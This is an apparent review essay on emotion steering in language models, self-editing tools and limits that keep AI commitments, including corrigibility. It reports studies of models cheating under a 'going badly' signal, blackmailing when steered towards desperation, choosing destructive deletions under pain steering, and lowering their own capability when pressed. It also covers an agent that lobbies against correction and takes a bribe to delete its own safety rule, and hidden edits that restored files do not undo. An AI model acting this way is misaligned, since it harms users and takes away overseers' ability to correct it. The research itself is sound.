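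Some models matched people more closely when playing the responder in the ultimatum game, where anger can support the threat to refuse. In 18 of the 23 models, steering had a larger effect when the model reasoned step by step before choosing. Lin and colleagues suggest that a bias early in the reasoning can build up as the reasoning continues. But deliberation made Mythos Preview less destructive, so whether deliberation protects a commitment may depend on the model and on what the model is deliberating about.

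A vector for generosity gave clearer results than these emotion vectors. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived one from a game in which a model divides money as it likes. In the trust game, steering towards generosity raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the model's money, and steering away reduced it to 2.8 percent. Steering had similar effects in other games. Perhaps generosity is easier to steer because it is more directly related to the choice being measured. The model played the investor, who has to trust the other player, so we can't tell from this result whether it would honor someone else's trust.

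### Emotions or concepts of emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

In June 2026, Goldenberg and Gross (the psychologist whose account of emotion regulation appears earlier) argued that the term still claims too much. They say that emotions have two functions in people, and that Claude's states perform the first only partly and show little sign of the second. Their objection doesn't rest on the model's lack of a body or conscious feelings.

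The first function is to interpret situations. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, depending on what it means to them. Claude's vectors respond to context, but Goldenberg and Gross point out that an emotion such as fear has no consistent signature in the human brain and varies between people and occasions. They think a consistent "afraid" vector is more likely to be a learned concept of fear than a state that functions like fear.

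This argument seems inconclusive. An artificial system might perform the same function more uniformly than a brain does, and Goldenberg and Gross accept that emotions could exist in something very unlike a brain. But a model that learned from human writing would need concepts of emotion anyway, if only to write about characters who have them.

The second function of emotion is to reorganize how a person thinks and acts. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to move, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors affect its output only as any other feature of the context would. Evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and responses would persuade them otherwise.

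Some of the steering results slightly resemble this. Steering the models' states changed how much Mythos Preview deliberated and how long Qwen persisted with honest attempts. Qwen's "going badly" signal also built up over several turns and fell after the model cheated. But these changes are narrower than fear's effects on a person, and in the steering experiments the researchers kept supplying the state from outside.

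How long these states last matters more for commitments than whether we call them emotions. Guilt can protect a promise because it is still present, or returns, when the person is tempted. A state that depends on the text the model is processing might return in the same way, but a change in the text might also remove it.

### What character would require

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, published in September, accepts that language models have functional emotions in a limited sense, but argues that they lack character, meaning stable dispositions that belong to the agent. On this account, character requires three further things:

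1. The agent must have something at stake. A battery that runs down limits what a robot can do, whereas a model can ignore a sentence about a low battery.
2. Its experiences must change it. Retrieving a record of a past favor is not enough for gratitude. The favor has to affect how the agent later sees its benefactor and what it feels bound to do.
3. It must have a lasting model of itself and values that persist across situations, including when nobody is there to approve.

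Zare thinks current language models fall short on all three. Even a model with a memory may just be reading its notes, and a personality that someone can change with a prompt or a steering vector is more like a setting than a commitment. Zare also cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer.

This is close to the difference between a passing feeling and a commitment that others can rely on. But reliability may not require everything on Zare's list. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem keeps its goals without a body or any emotional history, because it judges changes by its present values. Only the third condition on the list is clearly necessary for this kind of stability. The other two matter more if a commitment rests on something like gratitude or guilt.

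Zare proposes several tests. One would give an agent a computing budget that really runs out and check whether this reorganizes its planning in a way that merely describing a shortage does not. Another would disturb an agent's internal state for some time, then stop and check whether the agent returns to appropriate behavior without a reminder. Researchers would run the same test on a second system that behaves equally well in ordinary tests, but only because of a prompt. If both recovered equally well, the test would not have distinguished character from compliance.

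An agent could pass such tests and still be dangerous. Zare warns that a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one. An agent with a lasting desire for revenge, for example, might reliably carry out its threats. Zare also warns that giving an agent a stake in its own survival could make it harder to control.

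## Language models given tools to change their own states

In the steering experiments described so far, researchers chose the state and its strength. During 2026, several groups let the model choose instead. They gave it a tool (a command the model can issue by writing it out) that added a steering vector to the model's own activity or removed one. This crude form of self-editing gives a first idea of which states a model will give itself and which it will get rid of.

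Sauers and colleagues (2026), in *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features*, gave Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, a tool that strengthened one feature of its own activity, with immediate effect. The researchers encouraged the model to experiment, then asked it to ignore the topic of the text and rate from 0 to 100 how it felt with the feature strengthened compared to without. They were testing whether the model could report on its state, not when it would choose to change it.

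### Forty states on offer

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute studied the choices language models make when they can change their own states. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 40 steering vectors, derived from stories much as Anthropic's had been. The vectors represented emotions such as calm and desperation, as well as focus, honesty, and the effects of real and fictional drugs. Anthropic had found that desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat, so a model with these tools might be able to change how reliably it follows rules.

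One tool applied a steering vector at a dose the model chose, and another cleared all effects. In the placebo condition, the model had the same tools and instructions, but the first tool did nothing. This control is essential because a model might choose "blissful" for its name and then imitate how people write about bliss. Qwen3-32B did act intoxicated on placebo, so only a difference between the two conditions suggests that the model is responding to the steering.

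When the models could choose freely, both most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious". The smaller model also chose unpleasant states, such as melancholy, about three times as often when the steering was real as when it was a placebo. The larger model showed no such difference. Black and Bloom don't know why the smaller model did this. It may have been testing whether one state cancels another. Real steering may also have made its choices more random, since 38 percent of the vectors were unpleasant and a model choosing at random would pick them that often.

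In early runs, the models often took such large doses that they could no longer call the tool that clears the effects. They got stuck repeating themselves, sometimes in distressing language. Black and Bloom added a monitor that cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time. In Parfit's story, the man's drug wears off once the robber has gone, but nothing guaranteed that these models would recover. An agent that planned to switch off its guilt, cheat, and then restore its guilt would run a similar risk.

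The researchers also tested whether the models could tell which state they had been in. They hid the vector's name and steered the model while it processed a short conversation in which its own reply was blank. Then they switched off the steering and asked the model to pick the right description from ten. The model had written nothing while steered, so it could not infer the answer from its own words. For comparison, they repeated the question after erasing the traces of steering from the model's stored computations.

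With the traces, the larger model gave the right answer a probability 14.3 percentage points higher than without them, and the smaller model 8.2 points higher. Chance was 10 percent. About 4.5 of the larger model's points came from a short essay in the prompt arguing that models can introspect. Both models identified pleasant states better than unpleasant ones. If a partner asked such a model whether it still felt bound by a promise, even an honest answer would therefore be based on rather little information.

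### Ordinary and frustrating work

Black and Bloom then gave the models school-level maths problems and left the tools available. Neither model used them in the roughly 1,000 runs where they were optional. Both nearly always used them when the instructions required it. The smaller model's accuracy then fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's stayed at about 83 percent. Leaving the tools alone was therefore sensible, though the models may not have considered using them.

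The results were different when a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Some of the problems had no solution. The smaller model steered itself in up to 68 percent of sessions with a sarcastic user, but in only about 10 percent with a neutral or aggressive one. The larger model did so in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, whatever the user's tone. If the smaller model had been reacting to harsh treatment in general, we would expect aggression to have had more effect. Something about the sarcastic wording may have prompted it to use the tool.

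The smaller model most often chose productive states such as focus under frustration. Its second most popular vector was "dumbed down", which it had almost never chosen when free to explore. Black and Bloom suggest that this could work as an off-switch under pressure. However, they offered fewer vectors in this task, mostly productive ones, which weakens the contrast with free exploration. The model sometimes chose "honest", and in one published example it then said a little more bluntly that the problem was impossible. It rarely explained its choices beforehand.

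These two choices would probably have opposite effects on a commitment to give correct answers. A model that makes itself more honest when a user pushes it to agree is editing itself to keep to its rules, whereas one that makes itself less capable may become unable to follow them. The results also suggest that anyone who checks a model only during ordinary work could wrongly conclude that it never edits itself. This matters for commitments because temptation and pressure often come together. However, Black and Bloom ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon, and they warn that some of the work is rough.

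### Removing an imposed state

It is hard to tell whether a model is responding to a state or to the state's name. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this difficulty by not naming the state. They built one vector that runs from bad states, such as dread and weariness, to good ones, such as relief and serenity. They then tested self-steering in a single model, OLMo-2-32B. Each conversation went as follows:

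1. The model wrote two replies without steering.
2. The researchers told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its internals, but not what the adjustment did. It wrote two more replies while steered.
3. They told it that they had cleared the adjustment and gave it two tools. One applied the adjustment to its next reply, at an intensity it could choose. The other kept its next reply free of any adjustment.
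4. In each of eight further rounds, the model reported how things were going and could use a tool. The first round had no steering. After that, the adjustment was on unless the model overrode it.

The experiment included 200 conversations in each condition and used 16 random directions of the same strength as controls. The table shows how often the model removed the steering when it was on.

| Imposed state | Share of turns on which the model removed it |
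|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The comparison with random directions shows that the model wasn't just resetting anything that disturbed it. It was less likely to choose good states. In the first round, when nothing was imposed, it applied the full positive adjustment in 13.5 percent of conversations. It used the same tool in 10 percent of conversations in which it had experienced no steering, and chance could easily explain the difference. The hedonistic agent Everitt and colleagues describe would have chosen the positive state whenever it could, if it understood what the tool did.

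In one conversation, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, but it removed the negative state in the same reply. A model's statements about its feelings may therefore not reliably predict what it will do about them.

If guilt were as unwelcome to a model as this negative state, a promise that depended on guilt might not last long. Suppose the model had an independent 35 percent chance of permanently removing its guilt on each turn. The probability that the guilt would survive five turns is 0.65<sup>5</sup>, or about 12 percent. At the 7 percent rate for random directions, it would be about 70 percent. In the experiment, removal lasted for only one reply, so this calculation only illustrates how the effect of a moderate tendency to edit can accumulate over several turns.

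The model may also have noticed the negative state by reading its own gloomy replies. Berg and Kaiser say this experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the hidden state. Their main experiments do separate the two. A model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and then chose which to continue in. In the most careful version, the model wrote everything without steering. The researchers applied steering only while it reprocessed the passages about one zone, and switched it off before the choice. The visible text was the same in every condition, but positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone and negative steering made it less likely. This effect was clear in five of seven models.

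The effect was nearly absent in OLMo before it was trained to be an assistant, and appeared mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It was about as strong when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya instead of by the model. The state seems to have made the place look good or bad to anyone who might choose it, rather than leaving the model with a memory of its own feelings.

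Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in Claude, but Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that a passing state can still influence later choices through its association with something in the text. According to their summary, Sauers and colleagues also found traces of brief emotional steering hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) later. This could help stabilize commitments. A model that had associated guilt with cheating a particular partner might still avoid cheating that partner for a while after switching off the guilt. These experiments didn't test that, though, and an agent that could edit its stored computations might also remove the association.

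### Pain that models leave in place

Models don't remove every state we would expect to be unpleasant. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 models that distinguishes pain from fear, sadness and other bad states. It became more active when a user mistreated the model, but not when the user was suffering. They repeated Berg and Kaiser's removal procedure with OLMo-2-32B. The model removed the pain direction on 2 to 5 percent of turns, compared with 7 to 9 percent for random directions.

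Two other models never used the reset tool in about 1,400 turns each, although one described "a crushing, oppressive force that threatens to consume me". This is hard to interpret. The other model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had denied having feelings every time it was asked about its state, so its training may have discouraged it from doing anything about them.

In their main experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered models a choice between two buttons and described what each would do. They used versions of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained not to deny having inner states. In the title of an early version of the paper, they claimed that models act to relieve pain, but they reached a different conclusion after running further controls. The table shows some of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices.

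| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve its own pain instead of doing nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights instead of doing nothing | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Send the user a false answer instead of an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% |

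A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so deleting every copy would destroy it. Steering in the pain direction made the model less likely to choose relief that had no downside and much more likely to choose destructive actions, even though these brought it no benefit. Some models pressed the same button again more often when it had failed to stop the steering, but they did this almost as much when the steering was in a random direction, so the repeated presses may not have been a search for relief.

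When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the model named the harmful one both times on 52 percent of prompts, so it hadn't simply started to prefer harm. It also answered factual questions as accurately as before. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering disrupted the model's trained avoidance of harm. They compare this to how animals exposed to inescapable pain may stop trying to escape even when they can. The effect appeared only in a narrow range of doses. When users insulted the model without steering, it chose the harmful button in none of 560 cases.

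Avoiding harm is a standing rule that others rely on, though not a promise, and under this steering the model mostly broke it. A tool for removing the state would protect such a rule only if the model used it while in that state, and in the reset experiment OLMo rarely did. This casts doubt on the idea that a model could keep its commitments by calming itself down, because the states that most threaten a commitment may also make the model less likely to try to change them.

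### Control without tools

People regulate their emotions without a tool that acts directly on the brain, and researchers have asked whether models can do something similar. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models either to think or not to think about a particular word while writing something else, then measured how closely their activity matched a vector for that word. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues summarize his result in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) as showing that a model can shift its activity towards a concept.

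They also describe a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in which almost every model could make a concept easier to detect in its activity by thinking about it while copying a sentence. When the models were told not to think about the concept, it was about as detectable as if nobody had mentioned it. This suggests some ability to suppress an idea on request. However, an agent that stops thinking about guilt for one sentence may still have the motive to keep its promise.

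Baldelli and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. They gave each model a score calculated from the model's internal activity and asked it to raise or lower the score over many turns. At first, the models could write any sentences. Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models hardly moved theirs.

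The two successful models could move another model's score by about as much by writing sentences for it to process, so what looks like self-control may not be. They had probably learned from the feedback which sentences worked. In Gross's terms, writing such sentences is closer to choosing a situation than to changing one's response to it. It could still be a practical way for a model to edit its state. A model that wanted to feel less guilty could write about something else, and a partner who read the text might notice.

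The researchers then made the model repeat the same sentence on every turn, so that it could change its score only by processing the sentence differently. They compared these sessions with others in which the scores were random numbers. Seven of the ten models showed no control. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed a small effect, with scores up to 2 points higher when they tried to raise the score than when they tried to lower it. Telling the models how the score worked rarely helped.

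Most of the scores measured control over arbitrary patterns, and models may have more control over familiar states such as calm. The largest model tested had about 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger ones. But if the models in this experiment had similarly weak control over guilt, unaided editing would pose little risk to their partners, and the main risk would come from tools.

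Models can sometimes resist a state that someone else imposes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability while the steering was still on.

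Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way in 3.8 percent of its steered replies. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. Llama's recovery rate rose to 14.8 percent when it was instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any recovery that happened without one.

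The model recovered partly because it could read what it had written. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer also corrected itself, more often and more successfully than the steered model. But this doesn't fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic afterwards. Its answers improved about twice as much as when the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length. Switching off 26 features of the model's activity also reduced restarts by a quarter, which suggests that these features contribute to recovery.

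Such resistance could make a commitment more stable if someone tried to steer the model into breaking it. It could also weaken a commitment that depended on steering. If developers steered a model to be calm so that it wouldn't cheat, for example, the model might partly overcome the steering. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't tell harmful interventions from helpful ones. However, they steered it towards irrelevant topics, and a model that notices it has strayed into writing about body positions may not notice that it has become less conscientious.

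### A test with a promise in it

These experiments measured which states a model will enter, leave or resist, but none gave a model a promise to keep. OLMo removed a negative state that had no useful function in the conversation, and there was nothing wrong with doing so. We can't infer from this whether it would remove guilt that was helping it keep its word.

Researchers could study this by combining Berg and Kaiser's tools with the promise game. The model would promise to cooperate, and the researchers would then steer it with a vector for guilt at the thought of breaking its word. After its partner had made an irreversible decision to trust it, the model would get a tool for removing the guilt and would decide whether to keep the promise.

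The guilt vector would first have to make the model keep more promises than random vectors of the same strength do. This control matters because Lin and colleagues found that random vectors changed small models' choices about as much as emotion vectors did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model keeps 40 percent of its promises without steering, 90 percent with the guilt vector, and 60 percent with the guilt vector and the tool. Self-editing would then have undone 30 of the 50 percentage points that the guilt vector had added.

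Several variations would help to explain such a result:

| Variation | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The tool does nothing | Whether merely offering a way out leads the model to cheat |
| Breaking the promise pays no more than keeping it | Whether the model removes guilt just because it is unpleasant |
| The model can use the tool only before its partner decides | Whether the timing of the edit matters |
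| Using the tool lowers the model's payoff by 1 or by 7 | Whether a high edit cost protects the promise |
| The partner knows about the tool | Whether the power to edit makes the promise less credible |

One edit cost is below the 6 points that an agent gains by cheating in the promise game, and the other is above it. Points in a game may not motivate a language model, so the researchers would have to check whether larger rewards make it more likely to cheat. The model might also behave well because it recognized the test.

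Comparing guilt with concern for the partner would be most informative. The researchers could adjust the two vectors until each made the model equally likely to keep its promise when it had no tool. If language models judge edits by their current values, they should remove guilt that is merely unpleasant more often than they remove concern.

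## Limits on self-editing

In the promise game, the promise is protected when the edit cost is 7 but not when it is 1. The language models in the last section could change their states very easily, so anyone who wants to rely on such an agent has to make editing harder or restrict it in some other way. There are at least six options: locking some states, delaying edits, requiring an outside party's consent, recording edits where others can see them, allowing only edits that strengthen a commitment, and keeping edits small or temporary. People already use rough versions of several of these on themselves.

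### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he explains that people may want to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and two kinds of inconsistency over time. They do this by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or avoiding learning that they exist.

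Elster doubted that an agent can commit itself simply by deciding. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek explains, Elster held that a person prefers whatever they choose when offered the choice, so nobody can choose against their own preference. Once Ulysses prefers to go to the Sirens, his earlier decision can't stop him. On this view, an agent can commit itself only by doing something now that leaves it fewer options later.

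The rope holds Ulysses only because his crew refuse to untie it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the same man first tells them to keep him tied up and later tells them to let him go.

The crew should follow Ulysses's earlier order over his later pleas because he predicted those pleas when he gave it. The order's coming first isn't enough, since people often learn things that give them good reason to change a plan. But Ulysses would beg for release under the Sirens' influence whether or not release was wise, so the crew learn nothing new from his begging. If he nodded towards rocks ahead, they should look, because they can see rocks for themselves. Someone who has to approve an agent's edits to its own motivation could follow the same policy, ignoring pleas that the temptation would produce anyway and responding to facts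 they can check.

According to the University of Oxford's summary of the lecture behind the essay, Pelc also asked when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become a form of domination. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* reports that Elster later pointed out a related problem, that Ulysses binds only himself, whereas the people who write a constitution mostly bind later generations who never agreed to it. The law gets around this by treating the state as the same legal person throughout. An agent that has edited itself heavily may be more like a later generation than like Ulysses an hour later. Its partners would still want to hold it to its promises, with good reason, because they relied on those promises.

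### Rules that people enforce on themselves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, thinks people can commit themselves to a course of action without external restraints. His theory starts from the finding that people and animals discount future rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value rises very steeply just before it becomes available. A common formula for this value divides the amount of the reward by one plus a multiple of the delay.

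Suppose someone can get $40 by breaking a resolution, or $100 three days later by keeping it, and values each amount by dividing it by one plus the number of days until they receive it. Ten days beforehand, the $40 is worth $3.64 and the $100 is worth $7.14, so they intend to keep the resolution. On the day, the $40 is worth $40 and the $100 is worth $25, so they break it. Their preference changes one day before the $40 becomes available. If changes to their motivation took two days to work, they would have to request a change in favor of the $40 while they still preferred the $100, so they wouldn't request it.

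Ainslie's own solution is to treat today's choice as a precedent. Someone who gives in today will expect to give in next time, so a series of larger rewards is at stake. If the same temptation comes every week, the totals on the first day are as follows.

| Weekly choices considered together | Value of always giving in | Value of never giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | $25.00 |
| 5 | $50.86 | $46.77 |
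| 9 | $54.41 | $55.06 |

A person who sees nine or more choices as one therefore resists temptation. Ainslie calls a policy of choosing this way a personal rule. He thinks such rules are self-enforcing because people's hopes for the later rewards depend on seeing themselves obey. He argues that in Kavka's toxin puzzle you can commit yourself to drinking the toxin by staking your credibility with yourself, because if you break a solemn resolution this time, you will find it harder to believe your next one.

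The promise game shows how much this could help. Suppose that if the agent breaks the promise, neither it nor anyone else can rely on n of its later promises, each worth 5 to the agent. The agent then keeps the present promise when min(G, c) + 5n is greater than 6. With an edit cost of 1, two later promises are enough.

Fabio Paglieri's *Ulysses' will* (2012) distinguishes external constraints from personal rules by saying that using external constraints is self-control but not willpower. Personal rules don't need anyone else to enforce them, but other people can't see them, so they do much more to keep a commitment stable than to make it credible.

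Ainslie also describes how personal rules go wrong. When a choice matters mainly as a precedent, people start to argue like lawyers about whether it counts, and in extreme cases they follow their rules compulsively. A self-editing agent could also break a rule and then delete its memory of the lapse, which would leave it with no reason to trust itself less.

### Six limits in the promise game

The table shows how each limit affects the promise game, in which the agent gains 6 from breaking the promise, before subtracting guilt G and edit cost c. In the fourth row, p is the probability that others discover an edit, and L is the agent's loss if they do. In the last row, r is the share of its guilt that the agent can remove.

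| Limit | The promise holds if | Stability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the guilt | G > 6 | Yes | If others can check the lock |
| Delay edits | G > 6 and no edit can take effect in time | Against late temptations | If others can see pending requests |
| Require consent | G > 6 and the keyholder refuses | While the keyholder refuses | If others trust the keyholder |
| Record edits | min(G, c + pL) > 6 | If exposure is costly enough | If others know p and L |
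| Allow only strengthening | G > 6 after any strengthening | Yes | If others can check the rule |
| Keep edits small | min(G, c + (1 − r)G) > 6 | If the total is limited | If others know the total |

Of these limits, only the rule that allows strengthening helps an agent whose guilt starts out too weak. An agent with a guilt of 3 can't be trusted, so it gets 5. If it locked its guilt at 3, it would still get 5. If it could raise its guilt to 10 but not lower it again, its partner could trust it and it would get 10.

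That rule depends on knowing which edits strengthen a commitment, and an edit may strengthen one while weakening another. An agent that becomes more loyal to a friend may become more willing to lie for him. An agent can also strengthen a commitment too much and be unable to reverse the edit. Suppose keeping a lunch appointment would mean leaving a stranger to suffer a loss that the agent counts as 50. If the agent's guilt for missing the lunch would be 10, it helps the stranger, but if it has raised that guilt to 1,000, it keeps the appointment, and the rule forbids it to lower the guilt again.

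Locks on self-editing also preserve an agent's mistakes, including any it had when someone installed the lock. They are most dangerous when they bind an agent to a threat, since an agent that can't calm down will retaliate even after the threat has failed.

Delays restrict the agent less, because it can still change eventually. Suppose the agent makes a promise on day 0, its partner decides whether to trust it on day 10, and the agent has to act on day 20. Edits take 15 days to work. If an unexpected temptation arises on day 12, an edit can't take effect until day 27, so the promise is safe. But an agent that foresees the temptation can request an edit on day 5 to remove its guilt. Its partner finds the guilt intact on day 10 and trusts the agent, but the guilt disappears on day 20, in time for the agent to cheat.

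Letting the partner see pending requests would solve this. A longer delay alone would not, because the agent could make its request earlier. Any edit that takes effect by day 20 must have been in the queue by day 5, so on day 10 the partner can check the queue and decide safely. The delay only has to be longer than the time between the partner's decision and the agent's act. However, the delay also applies to urgent repairs, so an agent that discovered someone had tampered with its motives would have to wait 15 days to undo the damage.

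How well a consent rule works depends largely on who holds the key. With an edit cost of 1, the agent gains 5 by editing and cheating, so it would pay up to 5 for permission. A keyholder with nothing at stake might accept 2, like the third party in Schelling's story of the house. The partner would lose 10 by consenting, so the agent can't offer enough to get his consent. The person to whom an agent makes a promise is therefore a good keyholder. The target of a threat is a very bad one, because he would gladly consent to an edit that calmed the agent down.

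If the agent needs its partner's consent for every edit, the partner could also abuse the key by charging for harmless edits or refusing them out of spite. It would help if the key covered only the motive behind the promise and expired once the agent had kept its word.

Recording edits doesn't stop the agent from making them, so it works only if the agent loses enough when an edit is exposed. With an edit cost of 1 and a loss of 20 from exposure, others have to discover more than a quarter of edits for the promise to hold. If the loss is only 4, the promise fails even when discovery is certain. In anonymous one-time dealings, the loss may be close to zero. A public record can also harm an honest agent. If it shows that the agent has removed its anger, thieves will know that its briefcase is safer to steal.

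Small edits add up, as in the Gandhi example. Suppose an agent can remove only 5 percent of its remaining guilt each day, without penalty. If it does so every day, guilt that starts at 10 falls below 6 after ten days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total change since the promise, and someone has to remember the starting point.

Temporary edits are safer for promises than one might expect, because the guilt comes back. If an edit lasts a day and reduces the agent's payoff by 1, the agent has to keep renewing it until the guilt would have faded on its own. If that takes a week, avoiding the guilt reduces the payoff by 7, which is more than the agent gains by cheating. Threats are less protected, because someone who calms down on the one day when they could have sued may be furious the next morning, but by then the thief has escaped.

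### Agents that edit their own instructions

All six limits depend on people being able to tell when an agent has edited itself. Telling is harder with agents that run for weeks and keep memories. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides such an agent into five changeable layers and gives each an illustrative score for how hard it is to govern. A layer scores high if it changes often, strongly affects behavior, and is hard to undo and observe.

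| Layer | How others can observe it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Through behavior | 0.07 |
| Later training in how to behave | Through behavior | 0.08 |
| Description of its own character | By reading it | 0.02 |
| Memory | Partly by reading it | 0.61 |
| Changes to its weights while in use | Hardly at all | 0.90 |

The scores come from Tallam's own rough estimates, so only the general pattern matters. The third layer is usually a text file, sometimes named something like "soul.md", that the agent loads whenever it runs. Some agents can rewrite this file. Writing down an intention to be more decisive may change little for a person, but it can change such an agent's behavior at once. But people can compare versions of a file, require approval for changes, and restore an old one, so most of the six limits would be easy to apply to it.

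Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's old self-description is enough to undo an edit. The original description told the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, to be careful and open about uncertainty, while the edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. Some agents with the edited description also built up memories from conversations with users who wanted speed. In one condition, Tallam then restored the careful description but left the memories. A second model scored answers to five tasks, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice, from 1 to 7.

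| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | From the decisive period | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | From the decisive period | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the file removed only about a third of the change, so anyone who read the file would have thought the agent was careful when it mostly was not.

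The cause is less certain than the result, because the users had explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to them than completeness. The last agent may just have been following their wishes. To rule this out, Tallam would have needed an agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same requests. The test was also very small.

Either explanation is a problem for commitments, because a temporary edit could have lasting effects. If guilt behaved the same way, an agent that edited its guilt from 10 down to zero, built up memories in that state and then restored its old file would get back only about 3.2, too little to protect the promise. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changeable layer changes, and comparing its behavior over time with an earlier baseline instead of checking edits one by one.

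*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that keeps much fuller records. It has a persona document and a formal specification of its character, and it normally adds to its records without changing or deleting old ones, so its operator can trace each decision to its origins. One of its ten stores records readings of emotion-like states. Brady argues that nobody can trust a long-lived agent whose decisions they can't inspect.

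A record deters edits only if somebody is likely to notice them. The logs from a 23-day trial with one operator contain 24,035 entries of one type alone, so the probability p that somebody notices an edit may be low.

Springdrift also shows how an agent can change without editing anything. By default, its confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days. If it stored a promise as an ordinary fact, its confidence would fall to an eighth of the original level after 90 days. A lock on the agent's guilt would not help if the agent no longer believed it had made the promise. Storing the promise as a task might avoid this, but someone would have to anticipate the problem.

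Rules that developers train into a model are harder for it to change than a text file, because an agent that can edit only its files and memories can't retrain itself. In Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022, a model learns to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, called a constitution. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, likens the result to a conscience. Tallam thinks that self-written instructions don't usually override deeply trained safety behavior today, but that this could change once agents can alter their own weights.

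Even without such changes, a trained principle may not hold. Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that training often produces only surface habits, such as refusing certain requests. Users can get around these habits by setting one principle against another, for example honesty against avoiding harm. A partner would need evidence of how the model behaves under pressure, as well as a copy of its constitution.

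### An agent that protects its goal and accepts correction

If locking an agent's goal preserves mistakes in it, designers might want an agent that refuses to change its own goal but lets authorized people change it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist such corrections. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proposes a design for such an agent and tests it in a simulated car factory.

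The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, after which each petrol car costs the agent 2 points. The agent foresees this and can use some of its capacity to lobby for a later decision, which an ordinary agent does. If each round of lobbying can delay the button press by 1.5 steps or more, people never press it during the factory's 25 steps.

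Holtman removes the incentive by giving the agent a single payment when people press the button. Let V<sub>N</sub> be what it would expect to earn if it could carry on as before, and V<sub>S</sub> what it expects under the new goal. The payment is V<sub>N</sub> − V<sub>S</sub>, so its total after the button is

V<sub>S</sub> + (V<sub>N</sub> − V<sub>S</sub>) = V<sub>N</sub>.

The agent expects the same total utility whether or not people press the button, so it has no reason to lobby them about pressing it. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying completely and switched to electric cars when told to. The rule that keeps these totals equal is also part of the agent's goal, so the agent has a reason to protect the rule from tampering. Holtman proves that the design works in a broad range of simulated worlds.

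The goal-preservation theorem doesn't cover cases where an agent is offered a bribe to delete one of its own rules. In one example, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its payment rule. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the agent's goal. Since a petrol car is worth 2 points, this should increase the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, and in the simulation the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty works like the edit cost in the promise game, but is larger. A high penalty increases the bribe needed without making bribery impossible.

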